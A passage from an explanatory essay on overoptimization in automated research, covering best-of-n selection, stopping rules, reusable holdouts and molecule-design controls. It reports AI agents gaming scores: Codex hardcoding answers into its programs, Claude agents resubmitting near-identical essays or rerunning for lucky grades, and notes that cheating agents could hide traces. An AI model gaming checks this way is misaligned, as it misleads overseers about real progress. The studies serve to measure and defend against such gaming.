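No pipeline could recover all 9 to 13 points, because the highest test score among many programs is partly luck. But agents could get some of the benefit without seeing the test scores in advance. When the researchers took the three programs with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test, performance improved by about 10%. The top few by validation score also did better than the same number of programs picked at random, so the proxy was still useful for making a shortlist. A research pipeline has no test scores to show which of three finalists is best, but it can put far more resources into checking each program when there are three than when there are hundreds.

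When runs lasted 90 hours instead of 24, the actual medal rate eventually fell while validation performance kept rising. An agent that used tree search, which also explores less promising branches, improved for about 50 hours and then got worse. One that always built on its top scorer improved for longer, peaking at a medal rate of about 53% before it also declined. Later research, discussed below, attributes the decline on this benchmark to noisy evaluation. Stopping every run at 24 hours would have avoided the decline, but the best medal rate would have been 6 percentage points below the 53% peak.

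### How much of the score gain is real?

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between score and true value in a common kind of research loop, in which a language model edits a program, runs it and keeps the edit if the score improves. After 300 rounds on each of four tasks, gains in the score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on held-out tests. The score therefore overstated progress, but true value still ended above its starting point on every task.

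Part of that gap comes from differences in the material tested, not from selection. The held-out tests covered different material, so even a real improvement might only partly carry over to them. In the reasoning task, for example, the score came from school mathematics problems, while the held-out tests contained science questions and harder mathematics.

In a control condition that helps separate the two causes, the loop drew its edits at random from the model's first-round suggestions, so the model could not adapt its proposals to the score. Each held-out gain in this table is the score gain multiplied by the share of it that carried over.

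| Task | Score gain, adaptive edits | Held-out gain, adaptive edits | Score gain, random edits | Held-out gain, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model (nats per token) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (percentage points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning (percentage points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt optimization (percentage points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

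The adaptive loop raised the score about twice as much as the random loop, but the random loop achieved between 81% and 98% of the adaptive loop's held-out gain. Most of the extra score therefore brought little held-out improvement. A developer looking only at the score would have believed that adapting the edits had doubled the progress. With only three to five runs per task, even the adaptive loop's small held-out advantage could be noise.

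### Gains that carried over

The best evidence on the other side comes from work at Anthropic in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

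Selection was strong, since the teams scored roughly 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour and the agents built on whatever had scored well. Even so, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The chosen methods usually reduced the misbehaviour in conversations with an auditing model that invented new scenarios, and their benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

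The score was much harder to exploit than Smith's. For each kind of misbehaviour it combined three to five benchmarks. If c is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes on one benchmark, the score over k benchmarks is the geometric mean

$$(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k},$$

which the researchers set to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would score only 20%. Agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. Separate checks rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, or whose code used benchmark data.

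Chen and colleagues also tested teams that each optimized a single benchmark. One team worked on a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, but on a third it made the model worse by 11.9% of the gap. The researchers then gave three larger teams one jailbreak benchmark each. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they had not optimized.

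The main result is also limited, because a method can beat an untrained model even if the search has gone past the point where true value peaks. The researchers audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard for two kinds of misbehaviour, rating misbehaviour from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method near the bottom 7.8, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the winner scored 5.7 and the middling method 5.4. Selecting beyond the middle of the leaderboard reduced misbehaviour little or not at all in these audits, though eight methods are too few to establish a general pattern.

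In a longer run, the search did find exploits. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, with an extra check that the model had not started refusing harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed that check. The best submission to pass every check got 21.6, and every submission with a score in between also refused too much. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) uses the term *inversion* for cases where a candidate ranks higher overall because it damaged something that matters. Best-of-n on the score alone would have returned a less useful model. The developers avoided this because they had guessed in advance how an agent might cheat the score.

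They caught less of another side effect, a decline in the models' ability to follow precise instructions. In the main experiments, this ability declined in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points in five of them. The winning methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### The same agents with and without an exploit

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) accidentally gave agents an easy way to cheat and then removed it. The agents had to write a program that uses an error-filled transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person recited. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score measured error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

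In the first study, the agents were scored on the same recordings they could examine, and the scoring program printed the correct answer after each mistake. Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude 0.078. Much of Codex's lead came from writing the answers for individual recordings into its code. Its final programs each contained 19 to 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. Claude also stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, although it could have continued. The study had no held-out recordings, so it could not show how well Codex's programs would work on new ones.

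For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 of the 258 recordings, stopped printing the answers, told both agents about the hidden recordings and isolated each run from the others. Codex no longer memorized answers, but it still optimized the visible score heavily. They call the extra optimization "wasted effort, not poison". Two of its runs took 20 and 22 experiments and reached visible errors of about 0.008, but their errors on the hidden recordings were 0.087 and 0.079. The third run made only eight experiments and had a visible error of 0.045 and a hidden error of 0.088.

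Codex also did better than Claude at identifying and splitting the hidden recitations, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the agent that memorized answers to write the less general program. However, one Codex run mistook a non-recitation for a verse, which the full score penalized heavily. The best program from the study has since replaced the company's hand-built system. With only three runs per agent and four changes made at once, the experiment can't show which change stopped the memorization.

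Logs from automated alignment research show other ways for progress on a score to stop. In one run, agents had to improve an essay that a language model graded. They noticed that the grades were noisy and resubmitted nearly identical text, hoping for a lucky grade. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed. In another run, agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so firmly that further training would not remove it. Their methods reached the maximum score almost at once. Since the score could not rise further, the agents devised harder tests of their own and used them to find better methods. They did much the same when the researchers repeated the run.

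Deliberate cheating was less common in Anthropic's ten experiments. Another Claude model reviewed the logs and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. An agent trying harder to avoid detection could have left fewer traces.

### Why true value fell in some cases and not in others

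Part of the improvement carried over when the score covered several benchmarks, but almost none did when it covered only one. The number of candidates doesn't explain this difference. In Anthropic's jailbreak experiment, each single-benchmark team scored about 150 methods, roughly as many as a team in the main experiment, and the agents were similar. The main difference was the breadth of the score. A developer who only counts candidates would treat these searches as equally risky.

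Chasing a narrow score does not necessarily reduce true value, though. The jailbreak teams' winning methods did about as well as the untrained model on the benchmarks they had not optimized. Codex's extra experiments in the second Quran study did no visible harm either. In both cases the agents had adapted to details of one test that didn't matter elsewhere. True value falls only when the search replaces good candidates with worse ones. This happened with Smith's late programs, which scored higher on synthetic cases but did worse on real DNA, and with the rejected models in Anthropic's week-long run, which became less helpful.

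Those losses appeared at very high scores, while milder selection was usually useful. Even Smith's worst run improved on real DNA before it deteriorated. In Anthropic's two audits, moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle brought nearly all the benefit. These results support selecting moderately on the proxy, or using it to make a shortlist, rather than ignoring it.

Reaching the maximum score is not always a bad sign. The agents working on hidden behaviours reached it quickly because the test was too easy, whereas Smith's evolutionary programs reached it after adapting to the test cases for a long time. A developer can tell these cases apart by checking the programs on different data. In both, the proxy provides no further useful information.

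That check works only if the new data do not share the proxy's flaws. Akhbari describes agents that found shortcuts in their datasets, such as giving the most frequent answer to mathematics questions or grouping code by the language model that had written it. These shortcuts also worked on held-out examples, because those came from the same flawed datasets. A developer would see both the score and the held-out result rise and conclude that true value was still increasing. Smith's real DNA and Anthropic's newly invented conversations were better tests because they differed in kind from the proxy.

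## How many candidates should a pipeline compare?

The right number of candidates depends mostly on the evaluator. A pipeline can usefully compare more candidates when its evaluator has learned from more known outcomes, and fewer when exploits are common or do serious damage. Research evaluators have few known outcomes to learn from, so the right number for them is more likely to be in the tens or hundreds than in the thousands.

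### How much selection the data can support

Aouad and colleagues derived a law that ties the useful amount of selection to the data behind the proxy. Suppose the proxy learned from M comparisons, each recording which of two candidates was better, and selection may move the output by at most K nats of KL divergence. If true value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain over an unselected candidate is at most

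$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here p is the share of all possible candidates that could answer the question, so pM measures how much of the data bears on it. Up to constant factors, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Increasing only the selection pressure or only the amount of data therefore soon stops helping.

The proof first derives the limit on K by supposing that the selector has complete information about the candidates. If it ignored this information, the values of its picks would follow the same bell curve as the candidates' values. Raising the average value of its picks by x standard deviations takes at least x²/2 nats, so K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

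To find the limit set by the data, suppose instead that selection pressure is unlimited. M comparisons involve at most 2M different candidates and, in this model, give no information about any others, so picking a candidate outside the data yields only average value. The best option is the most valuable relevant candidate in the data, where on average at most 2pM candidates are relevant. Even if their exact values were known, the gain could not exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), because the highest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

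To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then recorded the highest true value each proxy reached under best-of-n. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99%, compared with 57% for a line in M itself. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, the √(log M) line explained about 95% or 96%.

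These results are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about as well. The fits concern the height of the peak, so they do not test the paper's stopping rule, which lets K grow like log(pM).

Best-of-n uses about ln n − 1 nats when n is large, so under the rule n should grow in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. The rule does not set n itself, because the proof that the gain is achievable uses the data less efficiently than the upper bound allows. With 100 comparisons, all relevant, the upper bound gives about 550 candidates and the achievability proof about 40.

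In the model, comparing more candidates than this wastes effort but does no harm, because the ideal proxy gives an average score to every candidate it has no data on. Real proxies often overrate such candidates.

For a research evaluator, a true comparison requires two ideas that somebody has carried out and judged. The Stanford study described earlier produced 43 such outcomes, at about 103 hours of work each. Ranking all 43 against each other would give 903 comparisons, but the data limit depends on the number of different candidates, not the number of comparisons. If all 43 projects were relevant to a new question, a selector relying on them alone could gain at most 2.8 standard deviations, which a perfect evaluator would get from about 200 candidates. If only one in ten were relevant, the limit would be 1.8 standard deviations, which a perfect evaluator would get from about 18 candidates.

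These figures are probably too pessimistic, since a real evaluator can generalize from one idea to similar ones and already has a lot of knowledge from its training. Citation counts could supply far more comparisons, but they are also only a proxy for research value.

### Trying again until something passes

Many pipelines generate candidates one after another until one passes a check, without ranking them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed why this often could not make weak models match strong ones, which had looked possible at the time. If the check sometimes passes bad work, a pass after many failures is less trustworthy than an early one, because the easy tasks have already been solved and mostly hard ones remain.

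Their cost-benefit model can be applied using figures they measured for a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In these figures, 58% of programming tasks are easy, and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. This gives the following chances on each attempt.

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is easy | Chance of a correct program that passes | Chance of a wrong program that passes |
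|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not, even if attempts use no resources. If the harm is twice the benefit, the developer should stop after one attempt. If it is more than about five times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

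The experiments used the ordinary tests from two coding benchmarks to select programs and much more thorough tests to determine whether those programs were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With smaller penalties, some models did best with many more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were also wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

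Those models are long out of date, but the argument still holds wherever a check passes some bad work and tasks vary in difficulty, as they do in research.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turned this into a formula for planning. Suppose each candidate is good with probability p, and the check passes good candidates with probability τ and bad ones with probability f. If the pipeline picks at random among the n candidates' passes, its chance of returning a good one is

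$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right), \qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

The fraction in front is the share of passing candidates that are good, and the rest is the chance that anything passes. If one idea in 100 is good, and the check passes every good idea and 5% of bad ones, then 10 candidates give an 8% chance of success and 50 give 16%. Adding more candidates can't raise the chance above 17%. Halving the rate of false passes would raise that limit to 29%, so after about 50 candidates the developer should spend any further money on the check. For best-of-n, the limit is the share of good candidates among the very highest scorers, which may be much lower if those candidates are exploits.

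Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that estimates these quantities from a small pilot, typically 32 labelled attempts per task. It then chooses how many attempts to make, which models to use and how much checking to do. On new tasks from seven benchmarks, its choices came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

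The reasons differed by task. When an agent had only one attempt at fixing a software bug, its success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% if fixes that a language model doubted were filtered out, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no others to submit. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. On graduate-level science questions with 64 candidates, using the majority of nine language-model judgements instead of a single judgement added 4.8 points. It added almost nothing on mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

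Iyengar's measure of success scores a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a false result in research can waste other people's work, so a planner that ignores this harm will recommend too many attempts.

A pilot also goes out of date when the generator changes. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong and found that it was higher for weak models. Iyengar presents the 17-model result as a replication of that work, but the two shares are different measures. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but its mistakes are harder to catch.

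### Selecting less hard from a large pool

The results described earlier put an upper limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good alternative. Huang and colleagues also proved that, for any small typical error ε in the proxy, the shortfall in some cases is at least about √(nε²), which grows with the number of candidates n. In the worst case, no choice of n brings the shortfall below about ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method gets it down to about ε. With ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01.

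Best-of-n has this weakness because a single number controls both how many candidates the pipeline looks at and how hard it selects. Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the two. It gives each candidate the weight

$$w = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\text{score}-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

with λ set so that the average weight is 1, and then draws a candidate with a probability that rises in proportion to its weight. A larger β makes the selection milder. Because scores have a maximum, no candidate can become more than a certain number of times likelier than it was in the generator's own output, and this limit doesn't grow with the pool. If the limit is 20, an exploit that makes up one in 1,000 of the output has at most about a 2% chance of being the final choice, against the 63% calculated earlier for best-of-n with 1,000 candidates.

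The developer still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on how inaccurate the proxy is and how rarely the generator produces good answers. In the experiments, the method mainly helped by protecting against a poor reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, taking the best of 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two best reward models, plain best-of-n did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but left n at 8,192.

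*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues against replacing best-of-n. Sriraman and Block measure success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. On that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, and the pessimistic method can be much worse. They agree that too large an n does harm and propose a variant that avoids this harm. Their measure suits chat answers better than research, because it counts a slight improvement and a breakthrough as equal wins. When a few results are worth more than all the others, average value is the better measure, and the earlier criticism of best-of-n still applies.

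A more direct approach lowers the scores of unusual candidates. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. They subtracted the network's prediction error, a sign of unfamiliarity, from each candidate's score. On school mathematics, the accuracy of plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. In research, however, the best ideas may also be unusual, and this penalty cannot distinguish an original idea from an exploit.

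### Setting n from a measured rate of exploits

A developer who keeps using best-of-n can run a pilot to choose n. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a sample of candidates with both proxy scores and true values and finds the n at which expected true value stops rising. That n depends mostly on the highest-scoring candidates, so a developer worried mainly about exploits can save work by scoring a large pilot pool with the proxy and carefully checking only the top scorers.

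Suppose a developer scores 2,000 candidates and runs a held-out evaluation of the top 50. The six highest scorers are exploits and the other 44 are not. The estimated exploit rate is r = 6/2,000, or 0.3%. Let v(n) be the winner's average true value when the pool contains no exploit, and let an exploit cost h, so that its true value is −h. The expected true value of the winner is then

$$(1-r)^n\,v(n) - \left(1-(1-r)^n\right)h.$$

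If ordinary candidates behave as in the earlier one-in-1,000 example and an exploit again means a loss of one standard deviation, the winner's value peaks at 1.24 standard deviations when n is about 38. If an exploit means a loss of ten standard deviations, the best n drops to 11.

Six exploits are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.11%, where the best n is about 85, to 0.65%, where it is about 21. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so if the true rate were at either end of that interval, a developer who used n = 38 would lose less than 0.1 standard deviations compared with the best choice. For exploits that lower value by about one standard deviation, a good rule of thumb is to set n to 0.1 divided by the exploit rate, which gives the pool roughly a 10% chance of containing an exploit.

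### When exploits are rare but serious

Finding no exploits in a pilot is less reassuring than it seems. If none of the 2,000 candidates had been an exploit, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, and at that rate the best n would be about 65. To justify comparing 1,000 candidates on the same assumptions, a developer would need a pilot of about 50,000 with no exploits, fifty times the number being compared.

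The problem is worse when exploits are very harmful. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit that does 100 standard deviations of harm, perhaps because a laboratory would spend years building on a false result. The best n is then about 230, but a pilot of 2,000 candidates has a 98% chance of containing no such exploit. A developer who saw none and then compared 10,000 candidates would choose an exploit almost 10% of the time. The expected true value would be about −7 standard deviations, even though more than 90% of runs would produce an excellent winner.

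The best number of candidates to compare, n, depends on the exploit rate multiplied by the harm per exploit, while the size of pilot needed to detect exploits depends only on the rate. If an exploit is ten times rarer and ten times more harmful, the best n is about the same, but detecting the exploit requires a pilot ten times as large.

Statistical modelling cannot fill this gap. When Iyengar tried to forecast how often the top-scoring software fix would be correct, the forecast depended heavily on the assumed distribution of the highest scores. Replacing the measured distribution with a bell curve turned an overestimate of 5 percentage points into an underestimate of 7. Small pilots based on older systems also gave poor forecasts for newer ones, so an exploit rate measured on an old generator could be just as misleading.

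Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible in practice to know the n beyond which best-of-n starts to do harm. A cautious developer could assume the highest exploit rate consistent with the pilot. After 2,000 candidates without an exploit, that rate is 0.15%, and if an exploit would do 100 standard deviations of harm, the best n is only three. If the developer could check each winner before anyone relied on it, so that an exploit did only one standard deviation of harm, the best n would rise to about 65.

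## When should a search that improves step by step stop?

A search that keeps revising its best candidate has no fixed pool of candidates, so a developer limits it by deciding when to stop. The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as 24 hours or 300 experiments. Many developers instead stop when the best proxy score has not risen for some number of steps. A third option is to take a second measurement from time to time and stop when it starts to fall.

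Stopping the search when the proxy stalls saves computing time but doesn't prevent overoptimization, because the proxy is by definition still rising during overoptimization. In Smith's worst run on DNA motifs, a developer who waited for the proxy to stall would have let the search run through the whole decline on real DNA.

A fixed budget limits the damage, but the developer has to guess where the peak lies. In the machine-learning competitions described earlier, stopping at 24 hours would have avoided the late decline but also missed the peak. A budget set in hours also goes out of date, because a faster agent gets further past the peak in the same time. The KL penalty, which works like early stopping, has a similar weakness because someone must choose its strength.

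### Stopping before the proxy stalls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires no second measurement during the run but does require a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

The analysis covers agents in small simulated worlds with a finite number of situations and actions. A strategy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Its total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so the proxy and the true value each have one direction in which they rise fastest. The angle between these directions measures the proxy's error, and it is zero when both rank all strategies the same way. The possible strategies form a solid with flat faces because the frequencies must fit the rules of the simulated world.

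The search starts inside this solid and moves in the proxy's direction. True value rises too, as long as its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. Eventually the search reaches a face and has to move along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, even though this may lower true value.

Suppose the proxy rises fastest due north and true value rises fastest 30° west of north. If a face turns the search to 50° east of north, both still rise. If the next face turns it to 70° east of north, each unit of distance raises the proxy by 0.34 but lowers true value by 0.17.

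Someone who sees only the proxy can still see its slope fall, from 1 to 0.64 to 0.34. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the slope keeps falling if the search always takes the steepest available direction. If the angle is at most θ, true value cannot fall until the slope drops below sin θ times its maximum. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step i for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

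where J is the proxy reward of strategy π, η is its list of frequencies, and ‖R‖ is the steepest slope the proxy has in any direction. With θ = 30°, the search stops when the slope falls below half its maximum, which is before the harmful turn in the example. Waiting for a stall means waiting for a slope of zero, and that is right only when θ = 0, for a perfect proxy.

The rule guarantees that true value never falls during the run. If the slope falls steadily, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true value of any point on the search's path. Both guarantees depend on θ. If the developer sets it too low, the outcome can be as bad as if the search had never stopped early.

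In 30,400 test cases with randomly drawn rewards, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops the search as soon as any true reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. In the four-fifths of cases with no fall, stopping early could only lose reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

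A research pipeline can't apply the formula directly, because nobody knows how to measure the distance between two programs or two papers in the right units. Estimating the angle also requires some measurements of true value. But the general warning probably still applies: a search that has to change its candidates more and more for each point of score is more likely to be moving away from true value.

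### How a held-out set wears out

Most developers will therefore need a second measurement, usually a score on held-out data. That score is an unbiased estimate only if it wasn't used to choose the candidate. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) includes checking a stopping condition among the common practices that can make a search overfit its held-out set.

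How fast the set wears out depends on whether later candidates depend on earlier answers. Suppose a developer fixes k candidates in advance and measures the accuracy of each on n held-out examples. With 95% probability, none of the k results is wrong by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}},$$

which barely grows with k. If candidates can depend on earlier answers, the error can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed this with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. The attacker submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each set that survives was slightly lucky on the leaderboard's examples, and the vote adds up the luck. With 4,000 examples, the formula and a simple calculation for the attack give these errors in percentage points.

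| Submissions (k) | Largest likely error, all candidates fixed in advance | Average error for the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 31 |

The vote's real accuracy is 50% in every row. After 10,000 submissions the leaderboard would show about 81%.

An analyst doing ordinary work can do the same without intending to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 random features and coin-flip labels. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training and the held-out data, then combined the 500 strongest. Measured accuracy on the held-out set was above 63%, although no method could really beat 50%.

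### Making the held-out set last

Both papers offer a remedy that works by revealing less. *Thresholdout*, the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each candidate, it takes these steps:

1. It compares the candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training score.
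3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the held-out data, so can't overfit to it. With n held-out examples, the number of queries can grow exponentially in n, provided the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than n². In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout brought the reported accuracy back to about 50%, within its threshold of 4 points. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so it supports the method but not the exact guarantee.

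A search could reasonably stop at the first answer that uses up some of the budget. This works only if the proxy and the held-out score measure the same thing on data from the same source. Smith's scores on synthetic and real DNA, for example, could differ from the start for reasons unrelated to overfitting, which could soon use up the budget.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler. It stores the best score published so far. If a new candidate beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it publishes the old one again, so a failed attempt reveals only that it failed. With a well-chosen margin, the error in the best score after k submissions is at most about

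$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

up to a constant, which grows far more slowly in k than √(k/n). A second version needs no chosen margin and accepts a candidate only if it improves by more than one standard error.

This version withstood the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, which is evidence that the Ladder helps. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition and got nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so the rerun shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

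The Ladder's published score never falls, so it can't show a downturn. A developer using it would stop after many candidates in a row fail to set a new record, and return the one that set the last record. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the held-out data required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten parallel agents with a ladder each would need about ten times as much. Giving them one shared ladder avoids most of that increase.

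### Compressing what an agent has found

Research agents may overfit to a held-out set much more slowly than the worst case suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents made up to several hundred attempts and saw a validation score after each one. On all eight tasks, the score on a separate held-out set followed the validation score closely.

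Their explanation is that good strategies are short. If a few words are enough to convey a strategy to another expert, it can't contain much information about the quirks of one validation set. To test this, another agent compressed each strategy into at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent followed the compressed version using only the training data. For 38 of 41 strategies, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it. Agents given an empty prompt only matched the searching agent's first attempt, so the short descriptions did convey what produced the later improvements.

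The researchers also replaced the numerical score with a single bit per attempt, showing whether the agent had set a new record. Agents with this feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Hiding the size of each improvement therefore seems to do little harm to a research agent's performance, and it keeps the held-out set useful for longer.

Then the researchers tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation examples themselves, told them to maximize the score above all else, and on some tasks made the validation set smaller or noisier. Validation scores kept rising while held-out scores stalled or fell. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. At all 38, fresh agents given 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the validation result. They failed at only 6 of the other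 64.

A developer could use such failures as a signal to stop, without setting aside another held-out set. But the test was easy in one respect, because the agents were training directly on validation examples, which a short description can't pass on. The signal would miss a shortcut that fits in one line and works on all the available data, like the habit Akhbari describes of giving the most frequent answer.

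The validation sets in the main experiments were also large, with at least 5,000 examples on most tasks, while Smith's proxy had 15 cases. This suggests that a search on a large, well-protected test can run for a long time before it needs to stop. Stopping the agents in the main experiments early would mostly have lost real progress.

### Control scores in molecule design

Drug researchers have tried using a second measurement to decide when to stop, in a setting much closer to scientific discovery. Programs that design molecules often optimize a model's prediction of whether a molecule will act on a target protein. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes and reproduces a 2019 experiment by Renz and colleagues that tracked two control scores alongside the optimized one.

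Renz and colleagues split each of three sets of known molecules in half. On one half, they trained the model whose score the searches would optimize, and a control model with a different random seed. They trained a second control model on the other half. All three were random forests, which score a molecule by the share of their decision trees that vote "active". As three search methods raised the optimized score, the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of the optimized model, and advised stopping when the control scores stop rising.

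Langevin and colleagues disputed this using molecules that no search had touched. They set aside a tenth of each dataset and added close variants of those molecules. Among the highest scorers, scores from the optimized model and the control model trained on the other half already differed by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimized model scored below 0.2 on this control. They used the relationship between the two models' scores in untouched molecules to predict the control scores during a search, and the actual scores did not fall below the predicted range.

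They then built two tasks on which the models agreed from the start, one with closely matched halves and one with more cautious forests. The gap almost disappeared during the search. But they also started the searches from molecules similar to those the models were trained on, so the better models may not fully explain the smaller gap.

This is good evidence that a gap between the two scores doesn't prove exploitation. The datasets had fewer than 900 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones, and with so little data a top scorer on one model will usually score lower on another. This effect is regressional Goodhart, and it would appear in a simple best-of-n. Langevin and colleagues' evidence against exploitation is weaker, because the predicted ranges cover 95% of individual molecules, while the curves inside them are averages, which can move a long way without leaving those ranges. They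 say that the searches may still have exploited the models.

The advice to stop holds however the dispute is resolved, because it depends on whether the control score is still rising, not on the size of the gap. Once the control score stops rising, further search has no measurable benefit, whether the search is exploiting the model's errors or has already gained all it can from the model. However, the control needs its own training data, and giving it half the molecules leaves a weaker model to optimize, which may be unacceptable when only 40 are active.

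Its larger weakness is that it can share the proxy's flaws. Even on the tasks where all three scores rose together, some searches produced molecules that no chemist would want, with long sulphur chains and repeated rings. A control model trained on the same kind of data and chemical features could not detect the problem, though a chemist could have by looking at a handful of molecules.

### Why not select on the second measurement?

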